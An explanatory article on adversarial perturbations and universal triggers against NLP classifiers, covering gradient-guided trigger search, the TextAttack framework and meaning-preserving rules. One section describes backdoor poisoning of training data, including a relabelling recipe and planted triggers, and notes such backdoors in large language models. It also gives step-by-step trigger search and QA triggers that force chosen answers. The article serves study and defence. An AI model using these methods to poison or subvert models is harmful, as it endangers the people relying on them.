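# Testing NLP models with edited text: replacement triggers, insertion triggers and changes of syntax

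## What are text perturbations and triggers?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Many NLP models read a text and return a label or a short answer. To grade such a model, researchers run it on texts for which people have already supplied the correct answers, and count how often the model's answers match. A good score doesn't show how the model reached its answers, so researchers also make small edits to the test texts, called perturbations, that should not affect the correct answer, and check whether the model's output changes. A trigger is a word, a string of words or an editing rule chosen because it changes a model's predictions, often on many texts.

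Take the sentence "The only good thing about these is that it's easy to set up." It comes from an Amazon review of some audio equipment, which Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) used as an example in *Model Robustness with Text Classification*. The review opens with "Sound stinks", so its correct label is negative. Here are three ways to edit the sentence:

- Replacement: "The only *fantastic* thing about these is that it's easy to set up."
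- Insertion: "The only *really* good thing about these is that it's easy to set up."
- Syntactic edit: "That it's easy to set up is the only good thing about these."

The replacement example comes from Singh and colleagues, while the insertion and syntactic examples are made up. A replacement swaps one word or token for another. An insertion adds anything from an adverb to a whole sentence and leaves the original text in place. A syntactic edit rearranges the structure of the text and is meant to keep the meaning. Researchers also delete and misspell words, and most of what follows applies to those edits too.

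### When a changed prediction is a failure

"The only bad thing about these is that it's easy to set up" is also one replacement away from the original. If the prediction changes on that version, the model isn't at fault, because the sentence no longer means the same thing. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a clear failure. A sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changed the rating to negative with 100% confidence.

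*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) uses $x$ for the original text and $y$ for its correct label, $x'$ and $y'$ for the edited text and its correct label, and $f$ for the model. The model is right about the edited text when $f(x') = y'$. But testers rarely work out $y'$ for thousands of edited texts. They assume that the edit is label-preserving, i.e. that $y' = y$, and count every case of $f(x') \neq y$ as a failure. This count is unreliable when edits don't preserve the label, and the paper cites evidence that a significant share of published edits don't.

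A fact-checking model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a search for words that would mislead such a model when placed in front of the claim. Eight of the 18 strongest triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "nobody". These words greatly lowered the model's score, but they also reversed the meaning of the claims, so at least some of the apparent errors may have been correct judgments of the altered claims.

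Some researchers deliberately change the correct label of a text, using the smallest edit they can. The model then fails if its prediction does not change.

An edit can preserve a text's label without preserving its meaning. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to a paragraph about Nikola Tesla adds to what the paragraph says but doesn't change the answer to a question about his walking habits. Wang and colleagues therefore treat meaning as a relation between the original and edited texts, and consider the label separately.

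### The three tasks

What counts as a label depends on the task, and three tasks account for most of the experiments.

Sentiment classification means labelling a text as favourable or unfavourable. The texts are mostly product or film reviews. A common test set is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2 in its two-label version), which contains sentences from film reviews.

In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", then "A man is making music" is an entailment, "The man is asleep" is a contradiction and "The man is famous" is neutral. The standard dataset is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Testers often edit only the hypothesis.

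Tests of question answering usually use SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The model gets a paragraph and a question and has to mark the span of the paragraph that answers the question. For example, one SQuAD paragraph contains the words "For exercise, Tesla walked between 8 to 10 miles per day", the question is "Why did he walk?" and the right answer is "exercise". Testers commonly add text to the paragraph. Because the label is a span of words, the model can be wrong in many more ways than when it chooses between two or three classes.

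### Tokens, gradients and access to the model

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. During training, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding gives, for each number in the list, how much the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly.

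In image recognition an attacker can use the gradient directly, by adding a little noise to every pixel. Text doesn't allow that. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "recommend" to "advocate", so the attacker has to jump from one existing word to another. The lecture slides of 姜 (2022), *Attacks in NLP*, show the usual workaround. If $\mathbf{e}_{old}$ is the embedding of the current word and $\mathbf{e}_{new}$ that of a candidate, then

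$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (\mathbf{e}_{new} - \mathbf{e}_{old}) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_{old}} \mathcal{L}$$

estimates how much the loss changes when one word takes the other's place. One gradient computation is then enough to rank the whole vocabulary. The estimate assumes that the loss is roughly a straight line between the two words, which it often isn't, so it makes sense to run the model on the top few candidates before picking one.

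All this needs white-box access, meaning that the tester can see the model's parameters and compute gradients. With black-box access, the tester sees at most the model's outputs. The term "black-box" covers testers who can send a model thousands of edited texts and read its exact probabilities, but also testers who must choose an edit before ever querying the model and so have much less information to work with.

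In the second situation, the tester relies on transfer, which means that a perturbation found on one model may also succeed on another. Singh and colleagues, for instance, collected swaps such as "good" to "fantastic" that had changed one network's decisions, then applied them to two networks of different design.

Edits also differ in how many texts they are meant to work on. An input-specific edit, such as the "spotless" swap, is tailored to one text and may not affect the prediction for another review. A universal trigger is the same for every text in a dataset. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a sequence of tokens that produces a specific prediction when attached to any input, and finds such sequences with a gradient-guided search. In practice, a trigger has to work on many inputs but not all of them. The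 paper gives two reasons why these triggers matter. Anyone who has the string can use it without access to the model, so it can spread. The trigger also reveals something about the model's general behavior, because it doesn't depend on one text's context.

### The four parts of a test

By 2020 researchers had published a good number of these attacks, each with its own code, its own sample of texts and its own target models, and comparing them was hard. Morris and colleagues wrote TextAttack, a Python library, to put them into one system. It builds every attack from four parts:

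1. A goal function, which decides whether the attack has succeeded. The goal may be untargeted (any wrong label will do) or targeted (one particular wrong label).
2. A transformation, which takes a text and generates possible edits of it.
3. Constraints, which throw out edits that stray too far from the original, for instance those with a grammatical error or a low similarity score.
4. A search method, which decides which of the remaining edits to try on the model, and in what order.

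The sentence "I highly recommend it" can illustrate an attack's goal, transformation, constraint and search, using invented numbers. The classifier labels the sentence positive, and the goal is to change that label. The transformation proposes "strongly" and "inordinately" for "highly", and "urge", "advocate" and "commend" for "recommend". A constraint on parts of speech would reject "I highly recommendation it" because it replaces a verb with a noun. The search begins by deleting each word in turn. Deleting "recommend" lowers the probability of a positive label by 0.48, deleting "highly" lowers it by 0.05, and deleting either of the other two words barely changes it. The search therefore replaces "recommend" first. The most damaging replacement, "advocate", lowers the probability to 0.53, so the label is still positive. The search keeps "advocate", tries replacements for "highly", and finds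 that the classifier labels "I inordinately advocate it" negative.

A satisfied customer probably wouldn't write "I inordinately advocate it", but under this scheme the sentence counts as a valid perturbation if it meets the constraints. Of the scheme's four parts, only the constraints stand in for label preservation, and whoever designs the attack sets them.

Here is how TextAttack breaks down five attacks, in simplified wording. Each attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and none of them changes stopwords such as "the" and "of".

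| Attack | Transformation | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Swap a word for a neighbour in an embedding space that keeps synonyms close | Word distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | Most important words first |
| PWWS | Swap a word for a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database | None further | Most important words first |
| BERT-Attack | Swap a word for one that a masked language model proposes | Sentence similarity, number of words changed | Most important words first |
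| Genetic attack | Same neighbour swap as TextFooler | Word distance, share of words changed, language-model score | Breed and mutate a population of edited texts |
| HotFlip (word version) | Swap a word for the one the gradient favours | Word similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Keep the best few candidates at each step |

The original library held 16 attacks. Nearly all of them replace words or alter characters, and none inserts a whole word or sentence or restructures a sentence. Only HotFlip's transformation uses gradients. The library's documentation now lists more attacks, including A2T, CheckList and CLARE.

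The scheme can also describe the missing kinds. For a universal trigger, the goal is a particular wrong label across a whole batch of texts, the transformation changes one token of the string attached to them, and the search follows the gradient. As a constraint, Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from their triggers on film reviews, because otherwise the search could put "amazing" in front of every bad review, which would teach us little.

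### How the results are measured

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 test texts right, so its clean accuracy is 90%. After an attack it gets 60 right, so its accuracy under attack is 60%. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turned wrong, which here is 30 out of 90, or 33%.

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives a real example, in which DeepWordBug attacks a classifier of film reviews by garbling characters. The classifier was right on 157 of 200 texts before the attack, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack succeeded on 128 of those 157 (81.5%) and failed on 29, so accuracy under attack was 29 out of 200, or 14.5%.

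When an attack only touches texts that the model had right, the success rate equals one minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. This formula need not hold if the tester applies a universal trigger to every text, because the trigger can also correct wrong predictions by accident. If it spoils 33 of the 90 correct predictions and corrects 3 of the 10 wrong ones, accuracy under attack is still 60%, but the success rate is 33 out of 90, or 37%, rather than the 33% that the formula gives.

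These figures depend on the attack as well as the model. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM (a type of recurrent network, older than the transformers behind today's language models) on 3,000 sentences from SST-2 and ran several attacks on it. On the same test set, its accuracy was 77.3% without an attack, 64.6% under HotFlip and 2.2% under TextFooler. The two attacks' success rates were therefore about 16% and 97%. Part of such a gap may come from a better search and part from laxer constraints, but the accuracy figures don't show how much comes from each.

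Not everyone defines "attack success rate" this way. In their question-answering experiments, Wallace and colleagues count a success only when the model returns exactly the answer they chose in advance, so any other wrong answer is a failure. Research on backdoors uses yet another definition.

### Two meanings of "trigger"

In the tests described so far, the model was trained normally, and the tester looks for a weakness that nobody put there deliberately. The best-known example is the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which Wallace and colleagues found by searching a film-review classifier. Adding these three words to the start of a favourable review often turns the prediction negative. The trigger looks like gibberish, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes a project that uses the same search to try to find grammatical ones.

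In backdoor research the trigger comes first. An attacker picks a word, plants it in the training data and teaches the model to obey it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) gives the current definition: the backdoor is a rule inside the model, by which the trigger brings out the attacker's chosen output while behaviour on clean inputs stays as it was. A typical recipe appears in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026): insert the trigger into 10% of the training texts outside the target class, relabel them as the target class, and train as usual. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, write the attacker's aim as

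$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta), y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(t^*+x;\theta), y_T)\right] \right\}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $t^*$ for the trigger and $y_T$ for the target label. The first term rewards correct answers on clean text. The second rewards the target label whenever the trigger is present, whatever the text, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

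In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*, Sun (2020) trained a sentiment classifier on data poisoned with short exclamations such as "Wow!" The attack succeeded every time the trigger was present. Accuracy on clean test sentences fell only from 92.85% to 92.02%, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have raised suspicion. The success rate is the share of all test texts of one class that the model classifies as the other once the trigger is added, including texts it would have misclassified anyway.

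Planted triggers can be extremely strong. Yang and colleagues tested a classifier in which the nonsense word "cf" had been planted as a trigger. When they inserted "cf" into strings of random words, the classifier labelled 99.56% of the strings as positive reviews. This research used models from 2020 and 2021. Researchers have since planted backdoors in large language models as well, and *You Are the Trigger* cites work in which the trigger is scattered in pieces across a conversation, or is the act of fine-tuning the model, rather than a single string.

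Sun notes that a backdoor, unlike the other kind of attack, requires control over training and has a trigger that works only on the poisoned model. Adding "Wow!" to the start of a review would probably have no effect on a clean classifier, whereas the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" doesn't require a poisoned model.

Backdoor research and adversarial testing both use the terms "insertion" and "replacement", mostly because there are only a few ways to edit a text. Sun lists addition, deletion, swapping and replacement as ways to make a backdoor trigger, and his examples ("happy" to "extremely happy", "happy" to "joyful") could also appear in an adversarial test. Backdoor researchers also reuse tools from adversarial testing. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* includes a backdoor called AddSent and credits it to Jia and Liang, whose 2017 work added distracting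 sentences to the test paragraphs of SQuAD but did not poison any data. Another of its backdoors, HiddenKiller, uses a rare sentence structure as the trigger and produces it with a paraphrasing network that Iyyer and colleagues built in 2018. A paper with "insertion trigger" in its title could therefore belong to either field, depending on whether anyone tampered with the training.

Planted triggers are harder to tell from accidental ones when only the finished model is available. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, also called trojans. One of the programme's main detection methods works backwards from a model to a string that sets it off, much as an adversarial search does. The programme also found that ordinary training can leave "natural trojans", shortcuts the model learned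 from its data that an attacker can exploit just like planted ones. A string found by such a search may therefore be the result of sabotage or accident, and one can't tell which from the string alone.

### From 2017 to 2020

The idea of adversarial examples came to NLP from image recognition. In 2017 Jia and Liang published *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. *Deep Text Classification Can Be Fooled*, *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* and Ebrahimi and colleagues' HotFlip appeared the same year. Work from 2018 includes the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, DeepWordBug by Gao and colleagues, the syntactic paraphrases of Iyyer and colleagues, the "semantically equivalent adversarial rules" of Ribeiro and colleagues, and Belinkov and Bisk's study of misspellings in machine translation. In 2019 Ren and colleagues published PWWS, Jin and colleagues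 published TextFooler, and in August Wallace and colleagues released their paper on universal triggers. In 2020 Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE and Li and colleagues' BERT-Attack used the masked language model BERT to generate replacement words, and Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method for writing behavioural tests by hand. TextAttack appeared in May of that year. In August Singh and colleagues, who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, combined the universal trigger search with rules for replacing and inserting words.

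## How is a trigger that works on any input found?

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token triggers, too many to try when testing each one means running the model on hundreds of texts. The search therefore uses the gradient estimate to pick the few tokens worth testing. That estimate comes from an earlier attack that edited texts one at a time.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

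In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) tried to make a news classifier assign stories the wrong topic by changing a few characters. In a story about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

To choose a single edit, HotFlip needs one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Trying every possible edit would take 13,800 runs of the model for a story of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

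The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else. Swapping character $a$ for character $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If $J$ is the loss on the correct label, the estimated effect of the swap is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

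and HotFlip makes the swap with the largest value. For a model that looks up an embedding for each token, this is the same as the embedding formula for word swaps given earlier.

One change is often not enough to mislead a classifier, so HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps the best few partly edited texts, extends each by one more change, and again keeps the best few. It has to recompute the gradient after each change because the gradient depends on the current text. When Ebrahimi and colleagues let the search change up to 10% of a story's characters, the classifier was wrong, with at least 90% confidence, on more than 90% of the stories.

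Words were much harder to swap, because a change such as "good" to "bad" also changes the correct label. To prevent this, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace stopwords. With these constraints, they found successful edits for only 41 sentences, about 2% of the test sentences the classifier had labeled correctly.

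### From one text to a whole dataset

Wallace and colleagues took over the estimate but applied it to added words, which leaves the original text intact. They also averaged it over many texts at once. Their search looks for the trigger $t$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{t} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f(t + x_i),\, y_T\big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the texts, $t + x_i$ is a text with the trigger in front of it, and $y_T$ is the wrong label that the tester wants. HotFlip raises the loss on the correct label, whereas this search lowers the loss on the target label. To turn positive reviews negative, it goes like this:

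1. Take positive reviews from the development set (data held back from training) and choose a trigger length, say three words.
2. Start with the trigger "the the the" and put it in front of every review in a batch.
3. Run the model, compute the loss for the label "negative", and average the gradient over the batch. This gives one gradient for each of the three positions.
4. At each position, score every token in the vocabulary by $(\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e}) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}} \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathbf{e}$ is the embedding of the current token and $\mathbf{e}'$ that of the candidate. Keep the 20 or so candidates with the lowest scores.
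5. Working from left to right, try these candidates in the trigger, run the model on the batch, and keep whichever gives the lowest actual loss.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the trigger stops improving, then measure its effect on the test set.

Step 4 is easy to do by hand if embeddings have only two numbers. Say the current token's embedding is $(0, 0)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$. There are three candidates:

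- $(1, 0)$ scores $1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times (-1) = 0.5$
- $(-1, 1)$ scores $-1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-1) = -1.5$
- $(0, 2)$ scores $0 \times 0.5 + 2 \times (-1) = -2$

The third candidate promises the biggest fall in the loss, so on the estimate alone the search would choose it.

That could be a mistake, because the gradient only gives the slope at $(0, 0)$. Suppose the loss around this point is $2 + 0.5x - y + 0.6y^2$, which has the same slope at the origin. The loss starts at 2. The third candidate would raise it to 2.4, while the second would lower it to 1.1. Step 5 detects this by running a forward pass on each candidate. The estimate is also biased towards distant tokens, because moving twice as far in the same direction doubles the predicted gain, and the straight-line assumption is usually least reliable far from the starting point. Another problem with three positions is that each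 gradient is calculated with the other two tokens held fixed.

Wallace and colleagues found that checking more candidates at each position helped a lot. Using beam search to keep several partial triggers made little difference for classification but a large one for question answering. They also restarted the search from random tokens and got similar losses each time, so the same model had several effective triggers.

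The method needs adapting for some models, such as ELMo, an older system for representing words. A word's embedding in ELMo depends on its neighbours, so there is no fixed list of word embeddings to score. Wallace and colleagues searched over single characters instead.

### How well the triggers worked

The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut an LSTM classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut its accuracy on negative ones from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers reduce accuracy more but are easier to notice. On positive reviews, a single word reduced accuracy to 46% and ten words reduced it to 13%. A nonsense string of four characters had a somewhat smaller effect on an ELMo-based classifier, reducing its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

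For natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues put one word in front of the hypothesis. They searched for trigger words using two models, then also tested them on a third, based on ELMo. The word "nobody" lowered accuracy on entailment examples from about 89% to 0.03% and 0.15% on the first two models. It transferred almost perfectly to the third, where accuracy fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. Triggers were much less effective on contradiction examples, where the five best lowered accuracy by an average of 8 to 19 points, depending on the model.

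"Nobody" may reverse the meaning of the hypothesis, however, because "Nobody a man is making music" could be read as a clumsy denial. Reversed meanings can't explain the whole effect, since one of the models labelled 98.4% of the entailment examples neutral when the hypothesis began with "Championship", which isn't a negative word. The effect is partly explained by which words tend to appear with which labels in SNLI's training data.

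The near-zero figures are also weak evidence that the gradient search is much better than random search. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, compared it with a search that draws 256 random word sequences and keeps the most damaging one. On entailment examples, three random words left 0.36% accuracy, so the gradient search, at 0.00%, had almost no room to do better. The gradient did help on positive film reviews, where the best random sequence left 49.2% accuracy and the gradient search left 18.9%.

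### Putting an answer in the model's mouth

In question answering, the tester can try to make the model give a specific answer rather than just a wrong label. Wallace and colleagues chose an answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for every question beginning with "where", and searched for words to put around it. One of the resulting triggers was "; into where : new york where people where where". They placed each trigger in front of the SQuAD paragraphs.

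They ran the search on BiDAF, a simple model by the standards of the time, and then tried the same triggers on three models not used in the search: QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF that represent words in other ways. The table shows how often each model returned exactly the chosen answer, in per cent.

| Question | Chosen answer | Answer alone, BiDAF | Full trigger, BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
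|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | to kill american people | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | donald trump | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | january 2014 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | new york | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

The third column is the control. Adding "january 2014" alone to a paragraph makes the model give that answer to more than a quarter of the "when" questions, so the rest of that trigger contributes only about 15 percentage points. For "why" questions, the words surrounding the target answer account for nearly all of the effect.

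Triggers can transfer to other models, but how well they do so varies widely. On the ELMo version, the "why" trigger did better than on the model it was made for, while the "who" trigger's success rate fell from 48.3% to 4.2%. The test has only 155 "why" questions, so the "why" figures are noisier than the others. When Wallace and colleagues ran the search on two copies of BiDAF at once, the resulting "who", "when" and "where" triggers transferred better in seven of nine comparisons. The biggest gain was for "where" questions on the ELMo version, from 5.9% to 30.7%.

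Anyone who has one of these triggers can change the answer inside it without searching again. When "los angeles" replaced "new york", the "where" trigger worked 49.2% of the time on BiDAF, slightly more often than the original.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 72% on "why" questions, much higher than any in the table. This appears to be the result for a shortened trigger on the ELMo version (72.9%). Wallace and colleagues chose which words to delete by querying the ELMo version itself, so this figure doesn't measure blind transfer.

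All of these models are small and date from 2019 or earlier. The same search found a prefix that made the text generator GPT-2 produce racist text. Later researchers found triggers for newer models that solve math problems.

### Searching without data, or inside the model

An outsider may have access to a model but not to the texts needed for the trigger search. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) generate these texts from the model itself. They start with a row of "the"s and use the gradient to find words that make the classifier as confident as possible of one label. For the positive label, this yields strings such as "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". About 300 of these strings then replace real reviews in the trigger search, which is otherwise unchanged. The method still needs white-box access.

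The search on invented texts found the trigger "useless endurance useless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. A search on real reviews found "worthless endurance useless", which also cut accuracy to 9.6%, so invented texts seem to work as well as real ones for this purpose. The 9.6% figure is less trustworthy, because "useless" and "worthless" are words a hostile critic would use. Singla and colleagues report that they removed the words in a sentiment lexicon from the vocabulary, but these two evidently stayed in.

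In *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023) attacked BERT and two similar transformers, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They searched for tokens that change the numbers in one of the model's hidden layers as much as possible, hoping the change would carry through to the output. The search doesn't require correct labels. They measured success by the fooling rate, the share of all predictions that change, whether or not they were originally correct.

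With triggers of up to six tokens, the average fooling rate was 43.2%, compared with 43.1% for a version of Wallace and colleagues' search. On a balanced dataset with two labels, a trigger that pushes every text to the same label changes only about half of the predictions, which is probably why many of the individual results level off near 50%.

The hidden-layer triggers transferred better from one model to another, by 9.3 points on average. But on a dataset of questions paired with sentences, they did worse than the older kind when moved from ALBERT to BERT (36.1% against 45.6%). Tsymboi and colleagues estimate that trying out all their settings took 325 GPU hours, compared with 5 for the older search.

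### Triggers that read like English

A simple filter would catch the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" because its words are rare. Song and colleagues calculated that they occur 14 times each on average in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. They used a text generator to write triggers that are harder to spot.

Their generator turns a list of random numbers, called a noise vector, into a short phrase. It had learned to do so from a large collection of ordinary English text. The search leaves the words alone and adjusts the noise vector $n$ in small steps:

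$$n_{t+1} = \Pi \left[ n_t + \eta \, \nabla_{n_t} \mathcal{L} \right]$$

Each step moves the vector in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the correct label, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the vector from moving too far from its starting point, because the generator produces gibberish from unusual vectors. Song and colleagues ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points, then picked the phrase that best combined low classifier accuracy with high probability under GPT-2.

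These phrases are more readable than those from the older search, but less effective. For positive reviews, the newer search found "but neither the", which lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 43.0%, while the older search found "drown soggy timeout", which lowered it to 18.9%. For negative reviews, the newer search found "combined energy efficiency", which lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 20.0%.

Paid raters who compared the two kinds of trigger found the new one more natural in 78% of judgments and the old one in 11%. When they saw a trigger attached to a text, they called the result natural 44% of the time for the new triggers and 23% for the old ones. They called unedited texts natural 83% of the time, so a careful reader would still notice something odd in many texts with the new triggers.

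Some of the triggers also transferred to BERT. Those made for the LSTM classifier cut BERT's accuracy by 51 points on negative reviews but only 14 on positive ones.

A readable trigger has a meaning, so it can change the correct label, a problem that gibberish mostly avoids. For SNLI, Song and colleagues found the trigger "he was jailed", among others. Adding it to the front of the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment examples from 89.8% to 0.06%. But if the premise is about a man playing a guitar, it doesn't follow that he was jailed and is making music. A person who reads the added words as part of the hypothesis would have to answer "neutral", so a model that gives that answer hasn't made a mistake.

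Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, looked for single words that would make a fact-checking model, a version of RoBERTa, misjudge claims when placed in front of them. The negation triggers such as "nothing" and "nobody" come from this search. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of a label's predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the model finds. On claims that the evidence supports, the score was 0.938 without a trigger, 0.017 with "nothing" in front and 0.014 with "only".

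Their remedy was to run a second model during the search, one that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. Each candidate word now gets the sum of two estimates, one for how well it misleads the fact-checker and one for how well it preserves the similarity between the original and edited claims:

$$\arg\min_{w} \; (\mathbf{e}_w - \mathbf{e}_\alpha) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_\alpha} \mathcal{L} \; + \; (\mathbf{o}_w - \mathbf{o}_\alpha) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{o}_\alpha} \mathcal{L}'$$

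Here $\alpha$ is the current trigger word and $w$ is the candidate, $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{o}$ are their embeddings in the two models, and $\mathcal{L}'$ is the loss that grows as the similarity falls.

The second estimate removed most of the effect. With it, the average F1 score under the ten best triggers for turning "supports" into "refutes" rose from 0.060 to 0.702. Part of that difference may arise because a search with two goals is worse at either one, so it isn't an exact measure of the share of false alarms. It does suggest that reversed claims accounted for a good deal of the original success. The filter still lets some reversals through, since "never" remained the strongest trigger, with a score of 0.048.

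Atanasova and colleagues then had GPT-2 write new claims from a piece of evidence and a handful of trigger words, and asked two annotators to rate and label them. The claims built on the second set of triggers read well (4.63 out of 5 on average), and the fact-checker's F1 score on them was 0.635. One claim it got wrong was "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", which the evidence states almost word for word. But the annotators often disagreed about the correct label, and a third person settled those cases. Because GPT-2 writes each claim anew, only the trigger words are universal.

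### When the trigger is an insult

The 2026 project *Universal Adversarial Triggers* went back to film reviews and tried to get readable triggers with two filters. The first admits only three-word sequences with a common pattern of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The second uses perplexity, a number that is high when a text is improbable under a language model, in this case GPT-2. The search ranks the remaining candidates by

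$$\text{classifier loss} - 0.00005 \times \text{perplexity} + 5$$

and prefers high values. The perplexity penalty is mild. A phrase with a perplexity of 2,000 loses only 0.1 points, whereas the classifier loss ranges from 0 to 5, so this filter mainly weeds out extreme gibberish.

The best-known trigger from this search is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". According to the project's abstract, its triggers lower accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%. Taken at face value, this is 25 points lower than Wallace and colleagues achieved, with more grammatical triggers.

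Here are three-word triggers for positive reviews from four papers. The classifiers differ somewhat from paper to paper, so small differences mean little.

| Search | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, text generator | but neither the | 89.0% | 43.0% |
| Wallace and colleagues | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Song and colleagues, rerun of the older search | drown soggy timeout | 89.0% | 18.9% |
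| *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, random search | pointless sooooo lifeless | 91.0% | 11.3% |
| Singla and colleagues, no data | useless endurance useless | 93.6% | 9.6% |
| *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, gradient and filters | irredeemably disgusting garbage | 91.0% | 4% |

More insulting triggers lowered accuracy further. The random search result is the most informative, because the search uses no gradient yet leaves only 11.3% accuracy, far lower than Wallace and colleagues achieved with a gradient. With both filters and a beam search added, random search found "next worthless misbegotten", which lowered accuracy to 9.0%. Even the handwritten trigger "bad bad bad" lowered it to 37.8%.

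Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words to prevent this. The project describes no such ban, and its rerun of their search returned "sucks lifeless lifeless". If a review opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and goes on to praise the film's imagination, "positive" may no longer be the correct label. A reader might call the review negative or mixed, or decide that the first three words don't belong.

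Many of the flipped predictions may be real errors, since a good classifier should arguably weigh three rude words against a whole paragraph of praise and not flip nearly every positive review. But the project didn't have anyone label the edited reviews, so the 4% mixes real errors with reasonable verdicts in unknown proportions. Testing what the filters achieve would require running them on a vocabulary without sentiment words and checking by hand that words like "useless" are gone.

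## How do replacement and insertion triggers try to keep the meaning?

A prefix such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" gives a review an opinion that its writer didn't hold. To avoid this, a tester can edit words inside the text and allow only edits that roughly preserve its meaning. Checking the meaning of thousands of texts requires some automation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used translation software in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, and people made the final check. Singh and colleagues used three automatic filters for single words in their 2020 paper on Amazon reviews.

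### From a paraphrase to a rule

Ribeiro and colleagues first look for a paraphrase that changes a model's prediction, then turn the change in wording into a rule to try on other texts. They get paraphrases by translating a sentence into French and Portuguese and back into English. The translation models give each paraphrase $x'$ of a sentence $x$ a probability $P(x' \mid x)$.

This probability is hard to compare between sentences, because all the paraphrases of a sentence share a total of 1. A good paraphrase gets a low probability if there are many others like it. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

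$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose a paraphrase has a probability of 0.05. If the original sentence also has 0.05, the score is 1. If the original has 0.6, the score is only 0.08.

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if it scores at least 0.0008. Ribeiro and colleagues chose this threshold because it best separated the paraphrases that paid raters had judged equivalent from the rest. At this threshold, a paraphrase can be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence.

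Say a model gives a different answer when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?" The pair suggests several rules:

- What → Which
- What color → Which color
- What + any noun → Which + the same noun

Ribeiro and colleagues apply each rule to a whole dataset and keep the rule only if at least 90% of the edited sentences count as equivalent to the originals. They reject "What → Which" because it also produces "Which is he doing?"

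Many of the remaining rules overlap, and nobody wants to read hundreds of them. The next step picks a small set $R$ that makes this sum as large as possible:

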